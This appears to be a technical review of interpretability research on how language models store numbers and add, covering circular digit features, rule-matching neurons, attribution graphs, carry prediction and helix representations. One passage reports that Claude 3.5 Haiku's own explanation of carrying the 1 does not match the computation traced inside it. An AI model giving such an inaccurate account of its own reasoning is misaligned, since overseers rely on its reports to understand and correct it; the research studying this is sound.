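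Some language models represent weekdays on a circle, but the space between two days may not mean anything. Engels and colleagues found that in Mistral 7B "very late on Monday" lies slightly towards Tuesday, as if the circle represented continuous time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this in Llama 3.1 8B in *Spokes, not a Ring*. Clock times moved a weekday by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart, and irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far. Moving a day halfway to its neighbour changed the model's predicted train time by less than 0.02 hours. When they moved the activity around the circle in equal steps at an early layer, the output stayed nearly constant close to each day and changed quickly in between. The model seems to treat the circle as seven separate states. There are also no values between consecutive last digits, so a ring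 of digits could well behave like ten separate features.

### Peaks that no probe can use

*Convergent Evolution* shows that a peak at period 10 doesn't establish that a model has learned last digits, though many researchers took it as a sign of this. Peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 appear in every system the team examined, including Llama 4, DeepSeek-V3, language models that aren't transformers, and GloVe, a much simpler set of word vectors. They even appear in a plain count of how often each number occurs in the training text, presumably because people write round numbers more often than others.

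For a controlled comparison, the team trained several models of around 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens. They then trained linear probes to read the remainder of each number from its embedding, and scored them with *Cohen's kappa*:

κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T)

On a scale where guessing scores 0 and a perfect probe scores 100, the transformer's probes scored 85 for the last digit, or about 87% accuracy. An LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time, had even more total power at the frequencies 1/10, 2/10, ..., 9/10, but its probes did no better than guessing.

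The paper's theorem explains how this can happen. The numbers fall into T groups by their remainder when divided by T. If Φ is the total power at frequencies 1/T, 2/T, and so on up to (T−1)/T, then Φ/N equals the average squared distance between the groups' mean embeddings and the overall mean. If Φ is zero, all the groups have the same mean and no linear probe can beat guessing, so some power at these frequencies is necessary.

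It isn't sufficient, because Φ depends only on the means. The proof uses embeddings with a single coordinate,

e(n) = A × (remainder of n) + B × (n/T, rounded down)

When B is tiny, all numbers ending in 7 sit close together and a probe can separate the ten groups. When B is large, the groups interleave along the line as 0, 1, 2, … 9, 0, 1, 2, …. A linear probe can cut the line into at most ten intervals, so with 1,000 numbers its accuracy can't exceed 10.9%. Yet Φ is the same in both cases, since it depends only on A. (With A = 1 and B = 10, e(n) is just n, an ordinary number line.)

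Noise has a similar effect and also leaves the peak visible. Suppose a coordinate contains a wave of period 10 whose height is a fifth of the random variation from number to number. Over 1,000 numbers, the power at that period would be about ten times the power at neighbouring periods, because the transform pools all the numbers. A probe has to classify each number separately, and the wave is far too faint for that.

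A probe's success depends on how far apart the group means are compared with the spread inside each group, measured along the best direction. In the LSTM this ratio was about a hundred times smaller than in the transformer. The variance inside the LSTM's groups was also 8,569 times larger in the widest direction than in the narrowest. The paper proves that, for a given Φ, the best achievable ratio of separation to spread can vary by a factor of up to T−1 times this variance ratio, or about 77,000 for the last digit. The height of a peak is therefore almost no guide to whether a probe will work. Adding residual connections to the LSTM, so that each layer added to a running total as in a transformer, lowered the variance ratio to 1,048 and raised κ for the last digit to 39.

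The transformer's κ was 85 for the last digit but only 64 for the remainder after division by 5, although the last digit determines that remainder. If the model stored the last digit as its parity and its remainder after division by 5, the remainder probe should have done at least as well as the last-digit probe. In this small model, the ten digits seem easier to tell apart than the five pairs of digits that share a remainder.

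In large published models, from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, both probes are nearly perfect. Llama 3 8B also scores 99.8 for remainders after division by 3. Yet Arora and colleagues found no neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that tracked this remainder in the answers to sums. A model can evidently store a remainder clearly in its embeddings without using it to add.

### What makes last digits readable

To find out where the readable digits come from, the team changed the training text of the small transformer in different ways. The peaks at 2, 5 and 10 survived every change, but the probe scores did not:

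| Change to the training text | κ for the last digit |
|---|---|
| none | 85.4 |
| the model sees at most 8 numbers at a time | 77.2 |
| it sees at most 64 tokens at a time | 72.0 |
| it sees only one number at a time | 45.0 |
| it sees only 2 tokens at a time | 40.6 |
| the numbers come from another document, in their original order | 28.8 |
| each number is drawn at random, with the usual frequencies | about 0 |

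The last row shows that frequencies alone produce the peaks but no readable digits. Since swapping in numbers from another document does so much harm, the words around a number must carry a good deal of information about its last digit. One possible clue is an ordinal ending such as "st", which can follow 21 but not 37. Other nearby numbers also help. The readable digits also seem useful. When the team trained the first and last of these models further on addition, the first learned much faster.

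Training on arithmetic alone can also give a model digit features that probes can read, depending on the tokenizer. The team trained transformers from scratch to add numbers of up to nine digits, split into three-digit tokens. Adding the tokens 608 and 729 gives the token 337 and a carry, so the model has to learn addition that wraps around at 1,000. Circles whose period divides 1,000 are well suited to this, and the probes for 2, 5 and 10 became nearly perfect. When every number and answer fitted into one token, nothing wrapped around, the frequencies varied from run to run, and the probes stayed near chance. This fits an earlier result from Zhou and colleagues, who used only single-token numbers and found that GPT-2 XL developed no short-period peaks when trained on addition from scratch.

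The periods also depend on how people write numbers. The team trained models on six-digit addition in three bases:

| Base | Remainders the probes could read |
|---|---|
| 10 | after division by 2, 5 and 10 |
| 15 | after division by 3, 5 and 15 |
| 16 | none |

Their explanation is the Chinese remainder theorem, the rule that turned "odd" and "remainder 2" into a final 7. It lets a model split addition in base 10 into two smaller, independent problems that use remainders after division by 2 and 5. Addition in base 15 splits the same way with 3 and 5. Addition in base 16 can't be fully split like this because 16 is 2×2×2×2, so any two of its factors greater than 1 share a divisor. That may be right, but parity is a smaller problem in base 16 too, since the parity of a sum depends only on the parities of the two numbers, and the model didn't learn it. Training on more bases would test the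 explanation. Base 14 (2×7) should produce readable remainders, while base 9 (3×3) should not.

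## Neurons and features that match patterns in the two operands

After attention heads have brought 36 and 59 to the "=" sign, the model still has to produce their sum, 95. Nikankin and colleagues argue that it does so with a "bag of heuristics", many neurons that each follow a partial rule and don't give the answer on their own. They place this between running a general procedure, such as column addition, and looking up a memorised answer.

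The correct answer to 226−68= is 158. Suppose one neuron adds a point to the score of every number from 150 to 180, a second adds a point to every number with a 5 in the tens place, and a third adds a point to every number ending in 8. Only 158 gets all three points. If the third neuron doesn't activate, the numbers from 150 to 159 tie for the highest score, and the model may answer 153 or 156.

### The circuit in Llama 3 8B

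Nikankin and colleagues studied Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They used the four basic operators with numbers from 0 to 300, and kept only problems that the model answered correctly with a single token. This excludes few addition problems for Llama 3 8B, which gets 97% of them right. Pythia-6.9B gets only 30% of additions and 4% of subtractions right, so its subtraction results cover a small minority of cases.

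Patching one attention head or MLP layer at a time showed a fairly simple route through Llama 3 8B:

1. At each number's own position, the first MLP layer adds information about that number. One of its neurons is active on numbers ending in 8, another on numbers above 100, and another on numbers near 17 or 170.
2. Attention heads copy this information to the "=" sign. Three heads matter for all four operators. One copies the first number, one the operator and one the second number.
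3. The MLP layers from layer 16 onwards combine the copies and promote the answer.

When the researchers kept information about earlier tokens from reaching the position that each of these three heads copies, the circuit worked as well as before. The copy of 59 therefore doesn't need to contain anything about 36, and the "=" sign is the first position where the model has to combine the two numbers.

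To check that this circuit was enough, the team replaced everything outside it with its average over arithmetic prompts. They then divided the score of the right answer by the highest score of any token. If NL is this ratio, the circuit's *faithfulness* is

F = (NL(circuit) − NL(nothing)) / (NL(full model) − NL(nothing))

where "nothing" means that every component has its average value. NL(full model) is 1, because the team used only correct answers. The average F over the four operators was 0.96. Six attention heads were enough for addition, subtraction and division, but multiplication needed 20 heads to reach 0.90.

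F can be high even when the circuit's answer is wrong, because it measures scores rather than accuracy. For example, if NL(nothing) is 0.6 and the circuit scores the right answer 19 and a wrong one 20, F is (19/20 − 0.6)/0.4, or about 0.88.

The circuit still contained whole MLP layers, so the team ranked the neurons in each layer by the effect of patching them and kept only the top 200 of 14,336 in each of the 16 later layers. Faithfulness remained high with about 1.5% of the neurons. The team chose these 3,200 neurons separately for each operator because the sets overlap only partly.

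### Matching neurons to rules

By looking at operand grids, the researchers drew up five types of rule. The examples are from Llama 3 8B.

| Type of rule | Example | Numbers the neuron promotes most |
|---|---|---|
| range | layer 31, no. 9208: the sum is between 240 and 270 | 254, 255, 253, 256 |
| remainder | layer 29, no. 1647: the difference is divisible by 8 | 192, 384, 288, 576 |
| digit pattern | layer 31, no. 2919: the sum has a 6 in the tens place | 164, 163, 464, 363 |
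| equal numbers | layer 30, no. 8806: both numbers in a subtraction are the same | 0, 000, 006, 002 |
| several answers (division only) | the answer is 4, 5 or 7 | 4, 5, 7 |

These neurons all promote possible answers directly, but others seem to prepare information for later layers. A neuron in layer 17 responds when both operands leave a remainder of 2 after division by 5, meaning they end in 2 or 7. The sum of two such numbers ends in 4 or 9, but nine of the ten numbers this neuron promotes most end in 2, so it seems to pass on a property of the operands rather than a possible sum.

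A neuron matches a rule if at least 60% of its strongest cells fit the rule. The number of cells checked equals the number the rule covers. The researchers chose the 60% threshold by estimating false and missed matches by hand.

Of the top 3,200 neurons for each operator, 91% matched at least one rule. A match to a broad rule is weaker evidence than a match to a narrow one. "The first number is even" covers half of the grid, so a neuron that had nothing to do with parity would still reach a share of about 0.5. The procedure also tries many rules on every neuron, including 83 remainder rules each for the first number, the second number and the answer, as well as ranges and digit patterns.

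The matched rule may also not be the best description of a neuron. The ten numbers that neuron 9208 promotes most are exactly 250 to 259, but the procedure labeled it with two ranges and "5 in the tens place". The ten numbers that neuron 1647 promotes most are all divisible by 16 as well as by 8, but the list of remainder rules stops at 15. The team acknowledges that people chose the rule types and may have missed the abstractions the model uses.

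### Removing the neurons, and why some answers are wrong

Removing all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on prompts that fit it by only 29 percentage points on average, from 95%. Removing neurons from several rules at once should do more damage. So for each prompt the team listed all the rules it fits, then set to zero the neurons that matched those rules best. Accuracy fell much further than when they removed the same number of neurons from rules the prompt didn't fit. Some of this difference comes from the matching itself, which favours neurons that promote the right answer. But the experiment shows that one can predict from the rules alone which neurons a given sum depends on.

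The same experiment worked on earlier versions of Pythia-6.9B, saved during training. Removing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero in every version from step 23,000 to step 143,000. The final set of rule-following neurons built up gradually over that period. At each stage, the neurons that would be in the final set accounted for an average of 79% of the contribution of all the rule-following neurons. There was no sign that the model had first used a different method.

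They next compared 50 problems that Llama 3 8B got right with 50 it got wrong. The problems it got wrong had slightly more matching neurons on average, so a shortage of these neurons does not seem to explain the mistakes. However, the total that the matching neurons added to the right answer's score was a little lower on those problems. A neuron can match a rule and still not activate on some of the prompts that fit it, or its output vector may promote the right number only weakly. The difference in score was small, and the comparison leaves out how much the neurons supported the wrong answers the model gave.

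### Two paths through 36+59

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind the account of Claude 3.5 Haiku that opened this report. The method uses a *cross-layer transcoder*, in which each feature reads from one layer and can write to the output of every later MLP layer. The version for Haiku has 30 million features. For a given prompt, an *attribution graph* shows how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer. The graph includes whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce as an unexplained error. It also takes the attention patterns as given, so it shows what information the heads moved but not why.

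For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the main features at the "=" sign form these two paths:

| Step | Path for the rough size | Path for the last digit |
|---|---|---|
| read one number | add something near 57 | add something that ends in 9 |
| combine the two numbers | something near 36 plus something near 60 | a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9 |
| describe the sum | near 92 | ends in 5 |

Both paths feed a feature for sums that end in 95, and this feature promotes the answer. Another path has intermediate precision. Lindsey and colleagues warn that such diagrams leave out most of what happens in the model.

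The features in the middle row, which the researchers call *lookup table features*, are there for a mathematical reason. A transcoder feature adds up what it reads and applies a threshold. If it reads the two numbers separately, its total before the threshold is g(a) + h(b), where g depends only on the first number and h only on the second. For any such feature,

[g(6) + h(9)] + [g(1) + h(4)] = [g(6) + h(4)] + [g(1) + h(9)]

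A feature for "the sum ends in 5" has to be active on both 6+9 and 1+4. Suppose each operand contributes a fixed amount to the feature, which is active when the total is above zero. The totals for 6+4 and 1+9 are made from the same four amounts as the totals for 6+9 and 1+4, so at least one of them must also be above zero. But 6+4 and 1+9 both end in 0, so the feature would be active on a wrong sum. A model can avoid this by using one feature for 6 and 9, another for 1 and 4, and so on, with a later feature that combines them.

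The same argument applies to order. A feature that reads the two numbers separately and is active on both 6+9 and 9+6 must also be active on 6+6 or 9+9. Sums such as 36+56 and 39+59 are therefore useful controls for a feature labelled "6 and 9 in either order". The argument doesn't cover Llama 3's gated neurons, because each one multiplies two values read from the residual stream.

**Interventions.** To test the graph, Ameisen and colleagues reversed groups of features in the real model, setting each to the negative of its normal value:

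| Features reversed | Effect on the answer to 36+59 |
|---|---|
| one number ends in 6 | 98 |
| one number ends in 9 | 91 |
| lookup feature for 6 and 9 | spreads over a range of about 5 |
| the sum ends in 95 | spreads over a wider range |

Reversing the feature for 6 suppressed the later features on the last-digit path but left "near 92" mostly intact. Reversing the features for rough size did the opposite. This is good evidence that the two paths are at least partly separate.

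The exact answers are harder to explain. Adding 9 to itself would explain the last digit of 98, but by the same logic the second intervention should have given 92, from 6+6, instead of 91. The team warns against reading too much into such patterns. They had to reverse features because setting them to zero often had too little effect. They think this is because the features capture only part of the mechanism.

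The same structure appears in other sums. The researchers took all features active on at least 10 of the 10,000 two-digit sums and computed the fixed weights between them. Most connections made sense given the operand grids of the features they joined. For example, lookup features fed the matching sum features and also directly promoted numbers with the right last digit. Almost no feature represented a complete answer before the last layers, much as Nikankin and colleagues found with neurons in other models.

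### The same features outside written sums

The lookup feature for 6 and 9 is also active in texts that don't contain a written sum. One is a table of astronomical observations in which each measurement lasts 38 or 39 minutes. The feature is active where a measurement starts at minute 6 and the model has to predict the minute it ends, 45. Another text has a column of costs that grow by about $9,000 a row, and the entry after $26,880 is $35,820. Presumably the feature is adding 26 and 9 to get the 35.

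In the journal citation described earlier, where the feature helps to predict the year 1995, Lindsey and colleagues found five features they had also seen in the graphs of ordinary sums. Two other groups of features supplied the second number, one for journals founded around 1960 and one for journals founded in years ending in 0. Suppressing the lookup feature had little direct effect on the predicted year and changed it mainly by weakening the sum features that come after it. An ablation test that measures only a feature's direct effect on the output would have made this feature look unimportant.

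A model also needs to use sums as intermediate steps without outputting them. In "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", the features for 4+5 promote the answer 9, but they also activate features that lead to 27. Other features that represent the type of expression favour the route to 27, and the model correctly outputs 27. How the model recognises that a table or a citation calls for addition is still unexplained.

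Haiku's explanation that it carried the 1 came from a chat version of the question. The researchers also computed a graph for that version and found the same lookup and sum features as in the bare sum. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the explanation doesn't match the calculation because the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people wrote, but had to learn to calculate without such a guide. The graph is incomplete, so it doesn't rule out some carrying, but it does show that the explanation leaves out steps that affect the answer.

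### Carrying

A feature for "the sum ends in 5" doesn't indicate whether there is a carry, because it should be active on both 36+59, which has one, and 41+54, which doesn't. A lookup feature for 6 and 9 is more informative, because 6+9 always produces a carry. But none of the features that Lindsey and colleagues describe for 36+59 represents the carry itself.

A separate carry is unnecessary if the estimate of the sum is accurate enough. Numbers that end in 5 are ten apart, so an estimate less than 5 away from the true sum is closer to it than to any other number ending in 5. For example, an estimate of 92 is 3 away from 95 and 7 away from 85. The tens digits alone can't provide this accuracy, because a number in the thirties plus a number in the fifties can be anything from 80 to 98, which includes both 85 and 95. The size path therefore also needs some information about the ones digits,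 which features such as "near 36" contain.

A model that writes one digit at a time has a harder problem, because it must produce the first digit before the others. *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) proposes that such models use only the next column to predict a carry. In 147+255=402, the middle digits add up to 9, which produces no carry by itself. But 7+5 carries a 1 into the middle column, which then carries a 1 into the hundreds. A model that uses only the next column lacks the information to determine whether the first digit is 3 or 4.

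Their rule estimates the carry into the current column from *t*, the sum of the digits in the next column, and *m*, the largest carry that could enter that next column. They compute *m* as 9/10 of the number of operands, rounded down, which gives 1 for two numbers and 3 for four. The carry into the current column is at least t/10 and at most (t+m)/10, both rounded down. If these bounds are equal, the model uses that value. Otherwise it picks one of the two at random. With two numbers, the bounds differ only when *t* is 9.

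Baeumel and colleagues calculated that this rule should get the first digit of a two-number sum right 97.4% of the time, close to the results for Gemma 7B (97.1%) and Mistral 7B (94.6%). With one solved example in the prompt, the models reached 98.0% and 97.5%. However, the calculation treats all 19 possible values of *t* as equally likely, and 9 is the most common. Ten of the 100 pairs of digits add to 9, so the rule should be right only about 95% of the time on random numbers. Gemma did better than that, so it probably has some information from beyond the next column.

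Tests with different kinds of carry give better support for the rule. For each kind, the researchers wrote 100 sums of two three-digit numbers:

| Kind of sum | Example | Does one column settle the first digit? | First digit in Gemma and Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| no carry, middle digits don't make 9 | 231+124 | yes | reliable |
| carry into the middle column only | 236+125 | yes | reliable |
| carry from the middle column itself | 252+163 | yes | reliable |
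| carry passes through a 9 | 246+155 | no | often wrong |
| middle digits make 9, no carry | 256+142 | no | often wrong |

The sums in the last row involve no carrying, so the difficulty must come from the 9.

The team also trained probes on the activity from which Gemma and Mistral predict the first digit. The probes identified the final digit with less than 24% accuracy in every layer, compared with 10% for guessing, and identified the middle digit more accurately. But the ones column affects the first digit only through whether it produces a carry, which these probes didn't test.

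Adding more numbers makes more columns ambiguous. With four numbers, the rule's answer is a guess when *t* ends in 7, 8 or 9. This happens in 30% of random columns, so the rule should get about 85% of first digits right (the paper's equal weighting gives 88%). Gemma's and Mistral's accuracy fell roughly as the paper predicts, but was somewhat below the prediction for sums of 8 to 11 numbers.

Llama 3 8B writes three digits per token, so the test used six-digit numbers, which take two tokens. The model handled a carry that started in the first column of the second token. Its accuracy on the last digit of the first token dropped sharply when the carry started one column further right and passed through a column whose digits sum to 9, as in 111382+111634. The model receives 382 as a single token, but seems to use mainly the 3 to determine the carry.

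### A carry as a continuous quantity

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, describe carrying as a matter of degree. They define the *carry potential* of a column as

Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

where r₁ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, r₂ the sum in the column after that, and so on. Rounding Φ down gives the true carry. For the hundreds column of 147+255, Φ is 0.9 + 0.12 = 1.02, so the carry is 1, but only just.

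Their hypothesis is that the model has an estimate of Φ with some random error, and rounds that down. If δ is the part of Φ after the decimal point, σ is the typical size of the error and Q(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z, then

P(wrong carry) = Q(δ/σ) + Q((1−δ)/σ)

Mistakes should be common when Φ is close to a whole number and rare when it is halfway between two. In a test on 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers in Qwen3-4B, which writes one digit at a time, off-by-one errors clustered where Φ was near a whole number. The formula explained 80% of the variation in the error rate, with σ at about 0.05.

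This value fits a one-column lookahead surprisingly well. Suppose the model reads r₁ exactly and assumes an average value for everything further right. The sum of three random digits has a standard deviation of about 5, and r₂ has a weight of 1/100 in Φ, so the resulting error in Φ is typically 0.05. What Wen and colleagues treat as noise inside the model could therefore come largely from columns that the model ignores. Sums such as 150+240, where Φ is 0.90, could distinguish the two explanations. Random noise of 0.05 would push Φ past 1 only about 2% of the time, but a model that ignored the ones column would have as much trouble with 150+240 as with 147+255, because the middle digits add up to 9 in both.

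Probes on the last layer of Qwen3-4B also point to carrying as the weak point. At one position in the middle of the answer, a probe read the last digit of the column's own sum with 98.6% accuracy and the carry with 96.8%. In a separate test, the team computed the answer's digits from these two readings instead of using the model's output:

| Column sum | Carry | Digits correct |
|---|---|---|
| from the probe | from the probe | 86.7% |
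| true value | from the probe | 90.5% |
| from the probe | true value | 96.0% |

Supplying the true carry helps far more than supplying the true column sum. The team also changed the model's output from 4 to 5 by shifting its activity from the average for one carry towards the average for the next. This is weaker evidence about carrying, because in the last layer almost any direction from the 4s to the 5s would have the same effect.

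### Errors in multiplication

Long multiplication involves a series of additions, so Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) tested in *Close enough?* whether the same error pattern appears there. They gave five small open models 16,991 problems, ranging from one-digit numbers to three-digit numbers times four-digit numbers. Problems with more carries were harder, but the errors didn't cluster where Φ was near a whole number. For Qwen3.5-2B on two-digit problems, Wen and colleagues' formula fitted the errors worse than a constant error rate did. One difficulty is that Φ varies far more in multiplication. It is always below 3 in sums of two or three numbers, but reaches 17 in 99×99.

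The pattern was different in the tens digit. Qwen3.5-2B got this digit wrong 3,542 times, but in 92.7% of those cases the wrong digit had the same parity as the correct one. Picking a wrong digit at random would match the parity 44.4% of the time, because four of the nine possible wrong digits share it.

| Model | Wrong tens digits with the right parity | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 92.7% | 56.4% |
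| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 69.5% | 60.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 67.9% | 50.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 45.2% | 25.0% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 44.0% | 28.8% |

The Llama and Gemma models show no effect, perhaps because they get so many of the problems wrong. But accuracy can't be the whole explanation, because the smaller Qwen3.5 model is more accurate than the larger one and has a weaker effect. Tokenization doesn't explain the difference, since Gemma also receives one digit per token, and putting spaces between the digits for Llama changed nothing.

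Qwen3.5-2B's errors in the ten-thousands and hundred-thousands places look more like those in addition. In these places, 64% and 85% of the wrong digits, respectively, were off by one, and few had the right parity. The model's wrong answers were usually about the right size, with an average error of only 1.1%.

Bolton and colleagues suggest that the model represents the parity of the tens digit more reliably than the exact digit, but they did not test this with patching or ablation. The model might do this by representing the product's remainder after division by 20. That remainder depends only on the remainders of the two numbers being multiplied, so a model could compute it without knowing the whole product. It determines the last digit and whether the tens digit is odd or even, but not the exact tens digit. If Qwen3.5-2B works this way, most of its wrong answers should be off by a multiple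 of 20.

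## How circular features carry out addition

On a circle with period 10, the digit 6 is at 216° and the digit 9 is at 324°. These angles add up to 540°, which is one full turn plus 180°, the angle of the digit 5. The full turn corresponds to the ten that a person would carry. This works for any two numbers a and b and any period T, because 360° × a/T plus 360° × b/T equals 360° × (a+b)/T. A model that places numbers on circles could therefore add them by adding their angles.

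### Why adding angles takes multiplication

The residual stream holds a point's coordinates, cos x and sin x, and not the angle x itself. Adding the coordinates of two points doesn't add their angles. To increase an angle by y, one has to rotate the point by y, which moves (1, 0) to (cos y, sin y) and (0, 1) to (−sin y, cos y). Since (cos x, sin x) equals cos x × (1, 0) + sin x × (0, 1), the rotation moves it to

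cos x × (cos y, sin y) + sin x × (−sin y, cos y)

The coordinates of this new point are

cos(x+y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x+y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

For the digits 6 and 9, cos x cos y is about −0.65 and sin x sin y is about 0.35, so their difference, cos(x+y), is −1. Since sin(x+y) is 0, the sum is at the point (−1, 0), which is at 180°.

Each term multiplies a property of one number by a property of the other. Approximating such a product takes several ungated neurons, but a single gated neuron comes close, because its activation is Swish(p) × q for two readings p and q. Two gated neurons with opposite gate weights and opposite output vectors can together compute p × q exactly, because Swish(p) − Swish(−p) = p. Four such pairs could rotate the point on one circle without error. Llama's architecture therefore allows exact angle addition, but this doesn't show that training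 produces it.

The final step needs no multiplication of this kind. If z is the angle of a possible answer c, then

cos(x+y−z) = cos(x+y) cos z + sin(x+y) sin z

This is 1 when c matches a+b on the circle, and less otherwise. The values of cos z and sin z are fixed for each token, so they can be part of its output vector, and an ordinary dot product does the rest. With several circles, the score of c is

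S(c) = Σ cos(360° × (a+b−c)/T), summed over the periods T

It depends only on how far c is from the right answer.

### Clocks and pizzas in small models

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) found this procedure in a one-layer transformer they trained on addition modulo 113, where the answer is the remainder of a+b after division by 113. The training set contained 30% of all pairs. The model first memorised these pairs, and only much later began to answer the remaining ones correctly.

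The trained model used waves at five frequencies: 14/113, 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 and 52/113. A formula like S(c), with a separate weight for each frequency, explained 95% of the variation in the model's scores. Of its 512 neurons, 433 mostly followed a single frequency. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores made the model clearly worse, while removing everything else lowered its loss by 70%. These frequencies are unrelated to decimal digits. Because 113 is prime, no frequency has an advantage over the others.

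Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named this procedure the *Clock* and showed that a similar network can use its circles differently. In their *Pizza* procedure, the network averages the two points instead of rotating one of them. The average is

cos((x−y)/2) × (cos((x+y)/2), sin((x+y)/2))

The average of the two numbers' points lies inside the circle, on the line through the centre at half the required angle. To double the angle, the network only needs absolute values, which ungated neurons can compute easily. But if the two points are opposite each other, their average is the centre. On a circle with period 10, this happens for both 1+6 and 2+7, so the network can't use that circle to distinguish a sum of 7 from a sum of 9.

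Because of this weakness, the score of the right answer in a Pizza network should shrink by the factor |cos((x−y)/2)|, so it should depend on the difference between the two numbers. Zhong and colleagues tested this by training networks on addition modulo 59 and keeping one circle at a time. In a network whose attention weights couldn't vary with the input, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the scores, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. A network with ordinary attention behaved like a Clock network. The Pizza network was right only 33% of the time with one circle but 91% with three, since numbers that are opposite on one circle usually aren't opposite on another.

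Models also differ in which circles they use. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that one-layer networks without attention use every available frequency for modular addition, while one-layer transformers use far fewer. Finding circles in a model's number embeddings therefore does not show how the model adds.

A small model can also reuse such a mechanism. In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) trained a two-layer transformer on sums modulo 59 whose operands were either numbers or letters with assigned values, such as b+14 after b=17. Attention looked up the letters' values, and the same MLP did the addition with or without letters. The MLP run alone was 99.94% accurate across all pairs of numbers.

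### The helix in GPT-J

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for the Clock in the general language models GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They concentrated on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters and ungated neurons. It correctly answered 80.5% of sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" proposes that the activity at a number *a* is a weighted combination of nine functions: *a* itself, and a cosine and a sine for each of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. The paper calls this shape a generalized helix, because a line combined with one circle makes a helix. It uses the three short periods because of peaks in the Fourier transform, and 100 partly because people write numbers in base 10.

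To test the fit, they gave GPT-J a sum with a different first number, such as 12+59, and replaced the activity at the 12 with the helix's reconstruction of the activity for 36. If the reconstruction contains what the model uses, the score of 95 should rise. They compared it with the real activity for 36 and with other reconstructions. One of these kept the top nine principal components, the directions along which the activity varies most. The table gives the average rise in the right answer's score, in the layer where it was largest:

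| Activity inserted for *a* | a+b | a−23 | a×1.5 | x−a=0, x= |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the real activity | 8.34 | 7.45 | 7.86 | 6.70 |
| line and four circles | 7.21 | 7.05 | 5.16 | 4.56 |
| four circles only | 6.83 | 6.52 | 4.85 | 4.34 |
| nine principal components | 6.13 | 6.16 | 6.65 | 4.77 |
| polynomial in *a* | 3.09 | 2.93 | 4.84 | 2.98 |

For addition, the helix produced 86% of the full effect, mostly through the circles. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no effect, so the formula isn't flexible enough to fit any arrangement of the numbers. But the helix did worse than the principal components on three of the six tasks tested, including one where the model only has to repeat *a*. GPT-J's representation of a number must therefore contain something besides these circles and the line.

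The rest of the proposed mechanism resembles the route that Nikankin and colleagues found in Llama 3 8B. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the circles for both numbers to the "=" sign. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build circles for a+b, and those in layers 19 to 27 convert them into scores for the answer tokens. In some layers, nine functions of a+b reproduced the activity at "=" better than 27 principal components did. Replacing the inputs of the 4,587 most important neurons with fitted formulas, made of periodic and linear functions of a, b and a+b, preserved about 75% of the performance those neurons gave with their real inputs.

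Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the central step, in which the MLPs turn the circles for *a* and *b* into circles for *a+b*. They suspect that GPT-J uses the angle-addition formulas, but it could instead use something closer to the Pizza algorithm.

Circles help because positions on a line are too imprecise for reliable addition, although adding them would seem simpler because it needs no products. The researchers fitted a line to GPT-J's number representations with an R² of 0.997 and used it to add. For sums below 100, this method was right less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J was right more than 80%. Even such a good fit leaves a typical error of about 1.6 in each number, and an error of 0.5 is enough to give the wrong whole number.

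When GPT-J gave a wrong number, that number was 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and 10 too high in 27.9%. The score formula predicts such errors. With equally strong circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100, the right answer gets S = 4. An answer that is off by 1 gets only 1.12, but one that is off by 10 gets 3.81, because only the circle with period 100 distinguishes it from the right answer. Missed carries are a less likely cause, since answers that were 10 too low were not significantly more common when the ones digits produced a carry.

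In Llama 3.1 8B, the helix modeled the first number well but the sum at the "=" sign less well. Kantamneni and Tegmark thought the model's gated neurons might add in some other way.

### Six months after August

*Arithmetic in the Wild* examines that step in Llama 3.1 8B, using questions such as "What month is six months after August?" The model seems to add 6 and 8 and convert 14 into February, rather than move around its circle of months. One sign of this is that, for intervals of up to 24 months, it was always right when the answer fell in the same year but only 55% of the time when it had to go past December. On a circle, going past December should be no harder than going past any other month.

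The researchers used distributed alignment search to locate the starting month, the interval and the answer in the residual stream at the last token. Just before the MLP of layer 18, swapping the starting month changed the answer as intended in 93% of pairs, and swapping the interval did so in 98%. Just after this MLP, the starting month was much harder to swap separately, but swapping the answer worked in 85% of pairs. The results for weekdays and hours were similar, so this MLP seems to do much of the combining of the starting point and the interval.

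**Swaps between tasks.** If the model answers the August question by computing 6+8=14, the activity after layer 18 should be interchangeable with that for "6+8=". The team swapped it within the directions found for both tasks:

- Moving 14 from "6+8=" into a question about months should produce February. Such swaps worked about as often as the model answers ordinary month questions correctly. For weekdays and hours, they worked at least 40% of the time.
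- Moving activity from "six months after August" into a sum should produce 14. More than 60% of such swaps produced the expected number or that number plus 100, and none produced a month.

March can correspond to a sum of 3 or 15, depending on the question, and the swaps from month questions into sums produced different numbers in the two cases. At layer 18, the model therefore represents the sum and not yet the month. For questions the model got wrong, such as twenty months after October, the swap still produced the correct sum, here 30, in 63% of cases. Many of the mistakes must therefore arise later, when the model converts the sum into a month.

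One would expect the extra 100 from circles, because the periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 all divide 100, so 14 and 114 sit at the same point on every circle. Something else has to indicate whether the sum is above 100. The researchers suggest that the model doesn't represent the hundreds for month questions because it never needs them.

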